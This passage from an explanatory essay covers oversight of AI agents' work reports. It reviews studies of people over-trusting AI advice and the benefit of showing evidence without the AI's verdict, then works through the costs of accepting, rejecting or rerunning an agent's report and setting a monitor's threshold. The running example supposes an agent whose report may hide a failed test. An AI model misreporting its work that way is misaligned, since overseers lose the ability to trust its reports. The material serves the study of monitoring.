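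An account of the steps seems to have reassured these people, but it made some of Chen and colleagues' models more suspicious. Nobody has given people the restaurant tasks, so the difference could come from the tasks as much as from the overseers.

In other experiments, people chose between an AI's answer and their own. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an AI contradicted participants' medical self-diagnoses. They switched to its suggestion in 148 trials and kept their own diagnosis in 176. When they kept it, they became less confident, as they should when a source with any credibility disagrees. When they switched, they were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. This can be rational only if they thought the AI was much more reliable than they were. With two possible diagnoses, someone who began 80% sure would have to think the AI was right at least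 94% of the time.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used questions on which the AI had low confidence. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong, which corresponds to a *d′* of only about 0.5.

Other people have resisted AI advice more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts changed a correct judgement to match wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They also corrected 29 errors by following good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and rejected correct advice more often. The 7% can't be compared directly with the 61%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right.

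Extra work can also make people less likely to correct an AI's mistakes, as in an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion is a promising remedy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI's help to judge whether statements were true. When they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 79.3% on the cases the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others. An interface for overseers could show the relevant log lines before the agent's report.

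### When to reject and when to investigate

A credence doesn't determine what the overseer should do. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose, with invented costs, that releasing a faulty version costs 20 units, holding back a good one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the work has an expected cost of 20 times the credence that a test failed, and rejecting it costs 5 times the credence that all tests passed. The two are equal when the credence in failure is

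5 / (5 + 20) = 0.2.

Above 0.2, rejecting is better than accepting. But the overseer can also investigate. If a rerun costs 1 unit and settles the question, it is the best choice between 0.05 and 0.8. With credences from the running example, the expected costs are:

| Evidence | Credence that a test failed | Accept | Reject | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **1.0** |
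| Report and log, with some doubt about the log's error rates | 0.79 | 15.8 | 1.05 | **1.0** |
| Report and log, with the log's error rates trusted | 0.96 | 19.2 | **0.2** | 1.0 |

An overseer who trusts the log's error rates should send the work back without a rerun, but if the overseer has modest doubts about those rates, a rerun is slightly better. A rerun would be less useful if it could repeat the original error, for example by skipping the same crashed tests.

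A team choosing settings for an automated monitor faces the same trade-off over many reports. Chen and colleagues calculate it for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, using their results without labels. Given no account of the steps, the models would miss 7 errors and wrongly reject 195 good recommendations. Given a detailed account, they would miss no errors but wrongly reject 300 good recommendations. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of the recommendations were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 285 times as bad.
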